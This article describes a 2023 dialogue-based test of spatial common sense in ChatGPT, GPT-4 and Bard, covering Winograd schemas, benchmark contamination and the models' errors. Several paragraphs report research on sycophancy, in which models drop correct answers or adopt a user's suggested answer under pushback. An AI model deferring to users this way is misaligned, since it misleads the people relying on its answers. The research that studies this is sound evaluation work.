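# Cohn and Hernández-Orallo's 2023 dialogue tests of spatial common sense in language models

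## Why the authors questioned models in conversation

The computer scientists Anthony Cohn and José Hernández-Orallo posted the preprint *Dialectical language model evaluation* on 22 April 2023. In February and March, they had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard everyday questions about space: what lies inside what, whether a large circle fits into a small one, and what happens to a chain when someone picks up one end and walks away. They asked by hand, in conversation, and based each question on the last answer. They called this dialectical evaluation. The aim was to find failures and map where they begin, not to calculate an average score.

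Researchers usually test language models with static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that every model gets in the same form. By early 2023, language models scored well on several of these benchmarks for common sense, but Cohn and Hernández-Orallo doubted that the scores reflected real common sense.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had both long worked on related problems. Cohn is professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, where, according to his staff page, he founded a research group that focuses on qualitative spatial reasoning, which describes space with relations such as "part of", "left of" or "touching" instead of measurements. The group is best known for the Region Connection Calculus, and the 1992 paper that introduced it won a test-of-time award in 2020. Hernández-Orallo holds posts in Valencia and Cambridge and studies how to measure intelligence, in machines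 and elsewhere, the subject of his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. He also helped red-team GPT-4, which means attacking the model to find its faults. He is one of the many co-authors of BIG-bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks for language models, and he remarks on his web page that it measures only performance, despite the mention of capabilities in its title.

### Common sense and space without measurements

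Cohn and Hernández-Orallo take their account of common sense from Ernest Davis of New York University, who published a survey of commonsense benchmarks in 2023. Davis gives ten criteria. Most people share common sense, and it is largely sensible. It supports reasoning, has broad scope and does not depend on any one task or any one of the senses. It concerns generalities, not individuals. Nobody learns it from books or needs lessons in it, and it differs from expert, encyclopaedic and common knowledge. For example, it is common sense that a key in a closed box goes wherever the box goes, whereas it is common knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. Common sense works together with abilities such as language and vision and can be observed only through them, but it is separate from purely linguistic or purely perceptual interpretation.

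When Davis checked existing commonsense benchmarks against these criteria, he found that most contained substantial amounts of common knowledge and many contained obscure encyclopaedic facts. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore show little more than that a model has memorised many facts.

Spatial common sense meets the criteria rather well, and it seldom needs numbers. RCC-8, the version of the Region Connection Calculus with eight basic relations between regions, illustrates how much can be described without measurement. Two regions can be disconnected, touch from outside, partially overlap or coincide. One can also lie inside the other, either touching its boundary or not, which gives four more relations because either region can be the inner one. Exactly one of the eight holds between any two regions.

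The basic inference in such a system is composition, which means working out how x relates to z from how x relates to y and how y relates to z. Suppose a flower bed lies inside a garden, right up against its edge, and the garden touches a road. Then the bed either touches the road or is disconnected from it. If the bed doesn't reach the garden's edge, it must be disconnected from the road. But if the bed is disconnected from the garden, and the garden from the road, all eight relations between bed and road remain possible. A competent reasoner therefore has to recognise when no conclusion follows, as well as draw the right one when it does. Cohn and Blackwell (2024), who later tested language models on RCC-8 itself in *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, name geographical information systems, robotics and computer vision as applications of this kind of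 reasoning.

Besides containment and contact, the preprint lists direction and orientation, size, distance and shape as parts of spatial common sense. Everyday problems tend to combine several of these, and the best-known example in the field involves both size and containment.

### The case against static benchmarks

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, where that word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy wouldn't fit in the case because it was too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the case. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example, and in 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a test made up entirely of them. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as "pick the noun nearest the pronoun", gets one sentence in every pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%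 when the tester picks a sentence from each pair at random. Levesque and his colleagues also ruled out pairs that word associations would solve. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" fails as a schema because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

At the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, the best entry scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 Winograd sentences. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded that the challenge had largely been beaten but commonsense reasoning remained unsolved. Davis was conceding this against his own interest, as he had written most of the schemas. Douglas Hofstadter had warned him in February 2011 that the test would attract smart engineers with clever tricks for one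 narrow kind of sentence, and would do nothing for understanding.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo take from Kocijan and colleagues three explanations for how models can pass such tests without common sense: lax evaluation criteria, artefacts in the data, and leakage from the training data. The list comes from *Back to Square One* by Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who supported it with experiments.

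Lax criteria here meant marking each sentence separately. When Elazar and colleagues gave a point only if a model resolved both sentences of a pair, the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained on similar sentences, fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. That is the largest drop possible from 89.7%, so the model never got both sentences of a pair wrong. In the roughly one-fifth of pairs where it failed, it picked the same noun both times, even though the one word that differed between the sentences changed the correct answer.

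Artefacts are accidental regularities that reveal the answer. To look for them, Elazar and colleagues deleted both candidate nouns, which leaves a fragment like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody can solve that, so a model should score 50%. RoBERTa-large scored 60.7%, and 64.9% when given only the part of the sentence with the pronoun. Artefacts therefore helped the model, but not nearly enough to explain 90%. Elazar and colleagues attributed much of the rest to training on tens of thousands of schema-like examples. Without that training, and with the stricter marking, every model they tried in 2021 performed at chance.

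Leakage, or contamination, is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, and it is well documented. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported finding 132 Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format from the test's. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that it had deliberately included material from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks in GPT-4's training data, and it advised readers to take this into account when interpreting the score on one of them. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) recount in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that parts of BIG-bench also got into the training data by accident, and OpenAI then did not evaluate GPT-4 on that benchmark.

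It is less clear how much leakage inflates a score. Brown and colleagues rescored GPT-3 on cleaned versions of their benchmarks, and most scores hardly changed. But they could do this because they had the training data. Outsiders usually don't, because companies keep the training data of their best models secret, so they have no good way to tell whether a right answer came from leakage.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo add two more objections to these three. One is to the habit of averaging results. Both had co-written an article in *Science* on this problem with Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), which appeared eight days before the preprint. Its main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. The system misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time,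 a difference no one could have guessed from the overall figure. Averages over many tasks can also weight those tasks oddly. The BIG-bench leaderboard gives a task about understanding sports the same weight as one about causal reasoning, and hardly anyone defends or even mentions such weightings.

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to break results down by the features that matter and to publish the outcome for every test item. By one count, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues published item-level results. In a spatial example from Burnell's group, systems did much worse on one benchmark's problems about the concept "boundary" than on its problems about "top" or "bottom", a difference that an overall score would have hidden. The group acknowledges that dividing the data finely leaves few items in each category, and that some patterns will be due to chance. In a University of Leeds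 news item about the article, Cohn spoke of "often exaggerated" claims about AI systems and of the need to know exactly where their strengths and weaknesses lie. The *Science* article still proposes better benchmarks, while the preprint goes further and drops the fixed list of questions.

Many static benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer. This makes the task easier and gives the model more opportunity to exploit artefacts and leaked answers. Because a static test has no follow-up questions, a model that picks the right option for a bad reason still gets full marks.

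Cohn and Hernández-Orallo reason that if one assumes test questions have leaked into the training data, a wrong answer is still informative, because leakage cannot explain it, while a right answer may be mere recall. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model with a certain ability answers a two-option question correctly 95 times in 100, while a model without it guesses and is right 50 times. A right answer then favours the ability by 95 to 50, and a wrong one counts against it by 50 to 5. If leaked answers raise the second model's score to 85, a right answer favours the ability by only 95 to 85, but a wrong one still counts against it by 15 to 5, or three to one. A wrong answer can also result from an ambiguous question or an unlucky draw from a chatbot that varies its replies, so a single failure does not settle much but is a reason to ask again.

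An alternative is to keep test questions out of training data. Benchmark developers sometimes plant "canaries", marker strings that let model developers filter out the test, or they write new questions. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo call this impractical because new models appear so often. They still wrote some new questions, but published them with the transcripts, so later models could be trained on them. Contamination remains a concern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that it has worsened sharply within a month and now affects even base models, which have been trained on text but not yet tuned further. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues the claim in its title.

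### Why space, and why variants

The authors could have used the same method to test common sense about other topics, such as money or manners, but they give a few reasons for choosing space. Spatial reasoning should be fairly separate from language skill and from the rest of common sense, so a model should not be able to make up for poor spatial reasoning with fluent prose. It may also require a model of the world, or intuitive physics, which systems that have no body and learned from text seem unlikely to have. Finally, human spatial reasoning may rest on built-in assumptions about distance, size and orientation that came from evolution, and a language model would have to get these some other way.

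The claim about language is the weakest of these. A text-only test can examine spatial reasoning only through language, and a Winograd schema is worded as a question about a pronoun. "In" and "part of" are also easy to confuse in English, since a car can be in a garage without being part of it. A wrong answer might therefore come from a misread preposition rather than poor spatial reasoning. GPT-3.5 did get the trophy pair wrong in 2023, and gave grammatical reasons for its answers. Davis's criteria raise the same difficulty, since he thinks we only ever observe common sense through something else. The other two reasons are guesses about what spatial reasoning needs, and the authors present them as such.

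What they took from older AI research was a way of choosing the next question. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, had a term for how easily a set of facts can be modified to take in new circumstances: elaboration tolerance. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, worked it out on an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. The standard solution takes eleven crossings. Then McCarthy starts to change things:

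- The boat is a rowboat. Nothing should change.
- There are four missionaries and four cannibals. Now there is no solution.
- There is an oar on each bank, and the boat needs one oar to carry one person but two oars to carry two.
- One of the missionaries is Jesus Christ. Four can cross, because he can walk on water.

People adapt easily to such changes, but a program with the number three built into its description of the puzzle has to be altered by someone, which McCarthy called brain surgery. He also wanted to prevent cheating, the extreme case being a program that merely prints the known solution, so he required a program to solve any problem in a suitable set of variants. A language model that has memorised the answer to a benchmark question is much like the program that prints the solution, and it can also be tested with variants.

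McCarthy's concept of elaboration tolerance changes when applied to language models. He was concerned with how much one would have to adjust a formalism to fit a variant of the task. A language model contains no formalism that a tester can read, and Cohn and Hernández-Orallo call it an impenetrable black box, so they ask only how far the model can solve the variants. McCarthy could point to the axiom that stood in the way of a change, whereas a failed variant in a chat shows that something is missing without showing what. The variants are easy to make, however, because anyone can add a sentence of English to a conversation. Success then depends entirely on whether the model infers what follows from that sentence.

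A chatbot also keeps the earlier questions and answers as context, so the tester can build on them. One of the 2023 conversations begins with a gardener who ties long-stemmed plants to stakes to protect them from the wind, and the model has to explain why this helps. The model could repeat such an explanation from a gardening book. The tester then asks whether tying the plants would still work if the string were shorter than the distance between the plant and the stake. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo place this approach in the tradition of interviews and oral exams, and distinguish it from the Turing test, where the judge does not choose questions systematically.

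## How a dialogue test works and what it can show

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo questioned five systems in early 2023. Four came from OpenAI: GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, each in a chat version (the public ChatGPT site) and a playground version (OpenAI's page for developers). The fifth was Google's Bard, in the web version Google announced that March.

On the playground, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo gave the model no background instructions and set the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks the next word, to zero. They couldn't find out which settings the chat site used. The site's replies were longer and seemed to vary more, and they couldn't reproduce this on the playground with instructions such as "Explain your answer with examples". So when the two versions of GPT-4 disagree, the cause may be a hidden setting or chance. Bard offered several drafts of each reply, and the researchers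 used only the first.

The test consists of 13 numbered conversations with 49 prompts in all, plus a few extra prompts for Bard. Prompt 7.4 is the fourth in the seventh conversation. Some of the problems are Winograd schemas or come from the Commonsense Problem Page, a list of challenges that researchers compiled over the years. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo invented others. The main text of the preprint quotes chat GPT-3.5 almost exclusively, because its mistakes illustrated the method best, and replaces most of its correct replies with a tick. The other systems' replies are in an appendix, also posted separately as *Experimental results with GPT-3.5turbo, GPT-4 (with several interfaces) and BARD* (2023).

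### The questioner's moves

A conversation starts with an open question, such as how x relates to z if x is part of y and y is part of z. The models usually wrote more than the question required, which gave the questioner more to follow up on. ChatGPT-3.5 illustrated its answer to the question about x and z with a tyre, a car and a garage, wrongly treating the car as part of the garage. A multiple-choice test would not have revealed this mistake.

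If the reply was wrong or suspicious, the questioner could ask for a reason ("Why do you say that?") and then challenge it. The challenges vary considerably in how much of the answer they reveal. "Why doesn't 'it' refer to the case?" mentions the alternative, but the model still has to supply the reasoning. In the conversation about a chain, the questioner pointed to chat GPT-3.5's earlier claim that the last link could be in the middle and asked for an explanation. Other challenges nearly state the right answer, which makes the model's next reply hard to interpret.

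Next, the tester changes the wording or the objects. "Part of" becomes "in", then "contains", then "spatial part of". Tom and Ray, who throw a school bag down the stairs, become John and Frank. As with McCarthy's rowboat, these changes should make little or no difference. Other changes should matter, such as making the gardener's string too short to reach the stake.

Finally, the questioner can repeat the original question to see whether a correction has lasted. This happens in only one conversation, about a book and a bookcase, which also uses all the other moves.

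### The bookcase dialogue

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo wrote a new sentence modelled on the trophy schema: "The book couldn't stand upright in the bookcase because it was too small." Prompt 7.1 asks what "it" refers to. The answer they wanted was "the bookcase", but all five systems answered "the book". Chat GPT-3.5 added that the book was too small to fit properly.

At 7.2 the questioner asked why. Chat GPT-3.5 replied that "it" refers back to the subject of the sentence, which is the book. Chat GPT-4 claimed that the book was the only noun in the sentence, overlooking the bookcase. Bard wrongly claimed that the sentence was in the passive voice. The questioner then asked chat GPT-3.5 and Bard whether a pronoun always refers to the subject (7.3). Both correctly said no, which undermined the only reason chat GPT-3.5 had given.

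In prompt 7.4, the questioner objected that surely a book fails to fit only if it is too big. Chat GPT-3.5 apologised and agreed at once, but it rewrote the sentence so that the book was too big and "it" still referred to the book rather than the bookcase. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo comment that the model finally got the right answer and reason, though their table marks the explanation wrong. They then repeated the original question (7.5), and chat GPT-3.5 again said that "it" was the book and that the book was too small to fit properly. In 7.6 they changed "small" to "big", and the model correctly named the book, but always picking the subject would have produced the same answer.

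Both versions of GPT-4 responded differently to the challenge, agreeing that a book might be too big to fit but pointing out that the sentence described the book as too small to stand upright. A short or thin book might lean or fall over. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo concede in a footnote that one could argue this way, but they object that chat GPT-3.5 had mentioned fitting, not stability. That objection is fair against GPT-3.5, but both versions of GPT-4 had mentioned standing upright before they were challenged. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo still marked all five systems wrong on the opening question, for both the answer and the explanation, and gave GPT-4's defence of its reading half marks.

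On the toppling reading, "it" is the book whether the last word is "small" or "big", so the pair isn't a proper Winograd schema. This flaw matters less for chat GPT-3.5, which contradicted itself on any reading. It accepted that a book fails to fit only when it is too big, then one question later answered that a book was too small to fit. The dialogue is good evidence that GPT-3.5 was inconsistent, but hardly any evidence against GPT-4's grasp of space.

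### Separate marks for answer and explanation

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo marked each answer and each explanation as right, half right or wrong. They gave no mark where a model offered no explanation or where they had not asked the question, and in a few places they gave two alternative marks because they could not decide. They say the marks are their subjective opinion, particularly where a mistake is very small. They report no independent marker, so we don't know how often someone else would have agreed with them.

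The reason for two marks is that a model can reach the right answer by a bad argument, or argue well and answer wrongly. Prompt 5.2 asks whether a square with sides of length x fits inside a circle with diameter x. Playground GPT-4 began with "Yes". It then used Pythagoras' theorem to work out the square's diagonal:

√(x² + x²) = x√2 ≈ 1.41x

The square's diagonal is the longest distance between two of its points, and it is longer than the circle's diameter, so the model concluded that the square does not fit. It did not mention that this contradicted its earlier "Yes". A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so it had already written the "Yes" when it started the calculation.

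Playground GPT-4's response began with the wrong answer, "Yes", but gave the right explanation, and its last sentence would pass if marked alone. Separate marks for the answer and the explanation could have recorded this, but the transcript file has a cross for both. Chat GPT-3.5 also said yes and got two crosses, although it relied on the false claim that the diagonal is x, while playground GPT-4 could evidently do the geometry. Chat GPT-4 made the same calculation as playground GPT-4, began with "No" and got full marks.

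Later work supports marking the reasoning and the answer separately. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, a question and then challenged the answer eight times. In one example, when asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B reasoned its way back to the correct option, C, but then answered D. On two multiple-choice tests, when the model first abandoned a right answer, its written reasoning still reached the right option about half the time. With the reasoning mode switched off, the figure was 13 to 15%. Anyone who marked only the final answers would have concluded that the model had lost track of the correct reasoning.

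### Objections to the method

The questioner was looking for failures, so the results cannot show how often a model fails. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo would not dispute this. They even count it as an advantage that chatbots vary their replies from session to session, since one bad session is enough to show that a model isn't reliable on some question. But it does not support a comparison of totals, and they also chose which sessions to report. The transcript file ends with a list of further conversations, all with GPT-3.5, that they left out of the preprint. One tested the vague relation "far", and they noted that the model "did ok".

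Comparing the systems is also difficult because they were not all given the same prompts. At 7.5, the questioner repeated the original question to chat GPT-3.5 but gave GPT-4 a new objection: "But I didn't talk about falling over, only about fitting." The objection is mistaken because the original sentence does not mention fitting. The questioner had introduced that word at 7.4. Both versions of GPT-4 apologised but still insisted that the sentence was about standing upright, and received half marks.

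Several follow-ups also responded to mistakes that chat GPT-3.5 in particular had made. Only chat GPT-3.5 had said that the last link of a chain could be in the middle, so Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had to reword the question about it for the other systems, and they put the final question of that conversation to chat GPT-3.5 alone. A test shaped by one model's errors will probably make the others look better than they are.

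Cohn and Hernández-Orallo respond to a broader complaint that interaction is itself a weakness. They think it is also a strength, because a dialogue brings out explanations as well as answers. That is a good reason to hold conversations, but it doesn't justify adding up the results of different ones. They mention that each prompt depends on the last reply only as an obstacle to automating the method.

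Cohn and Hernández-Orallo do not discuss human performance, and nobody gave the 49 prompts to a group of people. This is a serious gap in a test of common sense, because Davis's first criterion for common sense is that most people share it. A few dozen volunteers could have shown whether the bookcase sentence has one natural reading or two.

A further objection is that the model's earlier mistakes can affect its later answers, because they stay in the same context that lets the questioner build on earlier replies. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo noticed that later prompts sometimes got better answers in a fresh session. They reported the single long session anyway because it showed "important and revealing mistakes", but they did not say how often a fresh start helped.

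*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) provides much better evidence on this. It split tasks that models could solve from a single message into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Across 15 models, average performance fell from 90% with a single message to 65% over several turns. The models guessed at missing details, proposed solutions too early and then relied on them too heavily. Their best attempts were only slightly worse than with a single message, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot.

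Most of the 2023 questions were complete when asked, so the models had less to guess and the drop may have been smaller. But if conversation mainly makes a model less reliable, a mistake at the fifth prompt is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than the same mistake at the first.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) examined 729 GPT-5.2 replies from 150 real conversations. An AI annotator found that in 14% of them, something in an earlier chatbot reply had made the new one worse. For the three most common kinds of error, 96 cases, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the new replies again, and all 96 errors disappeared. Some would probably have disappeared on any second attempt, but it's unlikely that all of them would have, so the content of the earlier replies seems to cause more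 of these errors than their length does.

Something similar probably happened in 2023. After several questions about Tom and Ray on the stairs, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo asked chat GPT-4 whether John or Frank had reached the bottom. It answered "Tom". They rightly marked this wrong, but it seems more likely that the model carried the name over from the earlier questions than that it misunderstood stairs.

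### Spatial reasoning or deference

When chat GPT-3.5 gave in at 7.4, it may have detected its mistake, or it may just have agreed with the user. The second tendency, called sycophancy, was already strong in the models of 2023. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts that in that year's FlipFlop experiment, simply asking "are you sure?" reversed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. Commonsense questions may be especially vulnerable. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models gave way to objections more readily in conversation than when they judged the same arguments neutrally, and that the rates were highest on CommonsenseQA, a commonsense benchmark.

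The content of the challenge also matters. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effect of objecting from the effect of supplying an answer, mostly with small open models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered 81 factual questions wrongly and repeated the error when Tran asked again. Asking more times corrected two of these answers, and asking in a new chat corrected none. When Tran stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing. Objections that offered no alternative answer overturned right answers but did not correct wrong ones.

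Prompt 7.4 includes the answer, which is that something is too big, not too small. Tran's results suggest that a model would repeat those words whether or not it understood anything about bookcases, and chat GPT-3.5 did repeat them. Prompt 8.3 also gave the answer away. The questioner told the model that the sentence about Tom and Ray made sense if "he" referred to the correct person, and since the model had already tried Tom, only Ray was left. It switched to Ray and got full marks. Two prompts later, when John and Frank replaced Tom and Ray, it went back to choosing the thrower.

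GPT-4's refusal to give in doesn't prove understanding either. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, challenged five models on school-type maths problems, either by asking whether they were sure or by suggesting a fixed alternative that was always wrong. The later GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers on solvable problems, but also over 70% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek's R1 kept only 57 to 69% of its right answers and corrected most of its wrong ones. An examiner looking for failures tends to challenge only wrong answers, which would have made DeepSeek look like the better reasoner. In Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, 17 models answered clinical questions, and those that first declined to choose an answer later accepted right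 and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate.

Huang and Zhang (2026) made the most careful attempt to separate correction from deference, in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed the same exchange with and without the user's objection, to subtract the changes of answer that would have happened anyway. On arithmetic problems, they found a difference between two models that a simple count of changed answers would not have shown. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to recalculate when the user objected. With most of the polite objections, 70 to 91% of its replies contained visible working, compared with 15% without an objection, and the large majority of the replies with working ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without any visible working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

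Huang and Zhang also gave eleven models moral questions, which they assumed had no correct answer. In the ten models they analysed together, a mild opposing opinion shifted answers about 40 percentage points more where a model was undecided across repeated attempts than where it always gave the same answer. This complicates dialectical evaluation, which looks for the boundary of a model's abilities. If opinions affect answers to spatial questions in the same way, the user's opinion has the most influence near that boundary.

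Deference cannot explain errors in the opening answers, such as chat GPT-3.5's claim that a larger circle could fit inside a smaller one, because the questioner had not yet objected to anything. The opening answers and the answers to reworded questions are the dialogues' best evidence about spatial reasoning, although earlier exchanges can still distort the answer to a question reworded late in a conversation. Concessions to the questioner's objections are much weaker evidence. Since the questioner usually pushed towards the right answer, deference probably raised the 2023 scores.

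To find out, the authors would have had to challenge right answers as firmly as wrong ones, and to repeat some questions without the challenge. They came closest when they reworded the question about the chain to ask whether the last link could be in the middle. Every system that had not made this claim itself rejected it, but the question was mild and the questioner did not insist.

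## What the models got wrong

Most of the failures that Cohn and Hernández-Orallo discuss come from ChatGPT-3.5. Some involve inferences so simple that people hardly notice making them.

### Parts, directions and letters

If x is part of y and y is part of z, x must be part of z. ChatGPT-3.5 replied (1.1) that x and z might be physically separate. In its example of a tyre, a car and a garage, the tyre could be in the car's boot or even outside the garage. It made a similar mistake when "part of" was changed to "in" (1.2). Its example was then a cell in an organ in a body, and it replied that the organ could be in a different part of the body, although the cell would be there too. With "contains" (1.3) and "spatial part of" (1.4) it answered correctly, but added both times that this might depend on the context. All four questions need the same inference, so the wording probably determined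 whether the model made it.

The questions about direction were just as basic. Prompt 3.1 puts point b to the left of c and point d to the right of it. Chat GPT-3.5 correctly placed b and d on opposite sides of c. But when the questioner asked whether b was to the left or right of d (3.2), it replied that it didn't have enough information. Playground GPT-3.5 gave the same reply. It had earlier replied that the points might lie on different lines or planes, but b is still to the left of d as long as "left" means the same thing throughout.

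In 4.1, e is directly to the left of f, and g is directly above f, so e must be below and to the left of g. ChatGPT-3.5 gave this as one of several possibilities, including that e might be higher than g, which the question rules out.

ChatGPT-3.5 also wrongly answered that a capital Z turned by 90 degrees looks like an L (2.2), and described Z as two perpendicular lines. It correctly answered that a turned N looks like a Z (2.3), but described N as two diagonal lines meeting at a right angle. The right answer is hard to derive from that description, so the model had probably learned the pairing of N and Z from text.

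GPT-4 and Bard got all the rotations right, but two further prompts in *Experimental results with GPT-3.5turbo, GPT-4 (with several interfaces) and BARD* raise the same doubt about them. Both versions of GPT-4 and Bard correctly answered that an upside-down M looks like a W. When the questioner then asked for a description of a capital M (2.4), both versions of GPT-4 listed strokes that would draw something like a W. Bard described a vertical line with a horizontal line across the top and another across the bottom, which is a capital I.

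### Circles, trophies and school bags

Prompt 5.1 asks whether a circle b that is larger than circle c can move so that it lies entirely inside c. Chat GPT-3.5 said yes, and ended with a condition: the radius of b must be no greater than the difference between the radii of c and b. In symbols:

r_b ≤ r_c − r_b

The model's "yes" contradicts its own condition, r_b ≤ r_c − r_b. Since b is the larger circle, the right-hand side is negative, and no radius is negative. Reversing the subtraction gives r_b ≤ r_b − r_c, which would require c to have a radius of zero or less. GPT-3.5 answered correctly in the Playground, so the mistake on the chat site may have been due to random variation in the model's output.

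The trophy conversation was longer and went worse. For "The trophy wouldn't fit in the case because it was too small", chat GPT-3.5 wrongly took "it" to be the trophy, saying that the trophy is the subject of the sentence (6.1 and 6.2). The same rule would have given the right answer for "too big" (6.4), but this time the model chose the case. It then called the sentence contradictory and proposed changing "big" to "small", which would have produced the sentence it had misread earlier. When the questioner asked why "it" couldn't be the trophy (6.5), the model apologised and said that the trophy was the last noun before "it", although that noun is "case".

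Playground GPT-3.5 chose the trophy as the referent of "it" for both "too big" and "too small". Its explanation for "too small" was that the trophy must be too big for the case, so "it" must be the trophy. The explanation described the physical situation correctly but got the pronoun wrong.

Both versions of GPT-4 solved the trophy pair. Bard got only the "too big" sentence right, even though it recognised that sentence as a Winograd schema and explained where the name came from. Just before that, it had argued that "it" couldn't refer to the case because a case is not a living thing. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo remark that the trophy example is all over the web, though usually without the answer.

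The school bag conversation uses another Winograd schema, in which Tom throws his bag down to Ray after "he" reaches either the top or the bottom of the stairs. All five systems correctly answered that Tom had reached the top (8.1). With "bottom" (8.2), "he" must be Ray, because the bag travels down to him. Chat GPT-3.5 called this sentence contradictory because Tom couldn't throw the bag up to Ray if he was at the bottom. It ruled out Tom but didn't test whether "he" could be Ray. Both versions of GPT-4 answered "Tom".

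After the hint at 8.3, chat GPT-3.5 and both versions of GPT-4 changed their answers to Ray, but none of them applied the correction to the question about John and Frank (8.5). Chat GPT-3.5 named John, the thrower. Playground GPT-4 answered that it could be either man, and chat GPT-4 answered "Tom". Only Bard named Frank, but its answer had him reaching the bottom after the throw, while in the sentence he gets there before it. All the systems correctly answered that Ray ended up with the bag (8.4).

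### Strings, handles and chains

The conversations about the plant stake, the handle and the chain begin with published problems. Miller and Morgenstern list many of these, with variants, in *Common Sense Problem Page*, and want the core of any solution to be reusable for other problems. The problems therefore suit a test based on elaboration tolerance.

All five systems got full marks for explaining why staking protects a plant from the wind (9.1) and for characterising a handle (10.1), but they had more trouble with the variants. The good account of handles did not surprise Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, since the training data probably contained many definitions.

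If the string is shorter than the distance between plant and stake (9.2), it can't reach. Chat GPT-3.5 answered only that the string might not give enough support. Chat GPT-4 correctly answered that the string wouldn't reach, but then suggested getting round this by fixing one end to the stake, looping the string around the stem and fixing the other end to the stake too. That takes at least twice the distance, so the string would be too short for this as well. Playground GPT-4 gave the right answer.

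The questioner proposed a blunt cone as the drawer handle (10.2). If its wide base is against the drawer, the cone narrows towards the hand, and fingers will tend to slip off. ChatGPT-3.5 replied that it could be comfortable to grip, and at 10.3 confirmed that the base would normally be against the drawer. When the questioner suggested turning the cone round (10.4), the model replied that this might give a better grip. But it added that the user would have to push the handle inward instead of pulling it outward, although turning a handle round doesn't change which way a drawer opens.

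Both versions of GPT-4 also placed the base against the drawer, saying that the hand could then grasp the wide base. But in that position the base is flat against the wood and hard to grasp. Both changed their answers at 10.4, though the question had more or less prompted them to.

The longest series of errors concerns a chain. The first question (11.1) describes a chain made only of interlocking metal loops, like an anchor chain, and asks what happens if someone picks up one end and walks away. Chat GPT-3.5 correctly said that the rest would follow, but added that the chain would become longer and thinner, which Cohn and Hernández-Orallo comment is what Plasticine would do. The model then said that the last link might be near the middle (11.2), and described a chain as a continuous loop in which each link connects to the next (11.3), though they point out that such a chain would have no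 last link.

Under questioning, the model withdrew the claim about the middle (11.4). It still described a ship's anchor chain as a continuous loop with one end connected to the ship and the other to the anchor (11.5), although a loop has no ends. When the questioner asked whether "continuous loop" referred to the links or to the whole chain (11.6), the model replied that it meant the chain and that the links need not be loops. In fact, the links are loops and the chain is not.

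This dialogue is the best argument for the method. The reply to 11.1 contains a fairly minor mistake about stretching, which a marker might well have let pass. The much stranger claim that an anchor chain is a closed loop came out only because the questioner kept asking about the last link. Playground GPT-3.5 and Bard made the same claim.

Both versions of GPT-4 explained that an anchor chain has two distinct ends, but they still had trouble with how chains move. Chat GPT-4 predicted that the chain would get shorter and pile up on the ground as the person walked away. Playground GPT-4 denied that the last link could move at all without moving another (11.2), although large loops leave plenty of room for that. Each version correctly answered the question that the other got wrong.

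### Missing keys and a car that changes colour

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo invented two problems about object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. In the first (12.1), Mary leaves the car keys on the table and goes for a walk, and John puts them in his pocket. The OpenAI systems all correctly answered that Mary would expect to find the keys on the table. Bard replied that it didn't have enough information about "that person".

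Then the questioner added that the car was gone when Mary returned (12.2). Mary should now conclude that John has taken the car, and the keys with it. Chat GPT-3.5 suggested that she look on hooks, in drawers and in her purse, and said she could drive the car with a spare set of keys if she had one, even though the car was missing. Both versions of GPT-4 gave the expected answer.

The comparison is a little uncertain because the transcript file's version of 12.2 omits the preprint's statement that John was out. Both chat systems gave answers that treated John as being out. Playground GPT-3.5 had Mary ask John where the keys were, so it may have answered the version without that detail, which is harder because it isn't obvious where the keys are if John is at home and the car is gone.

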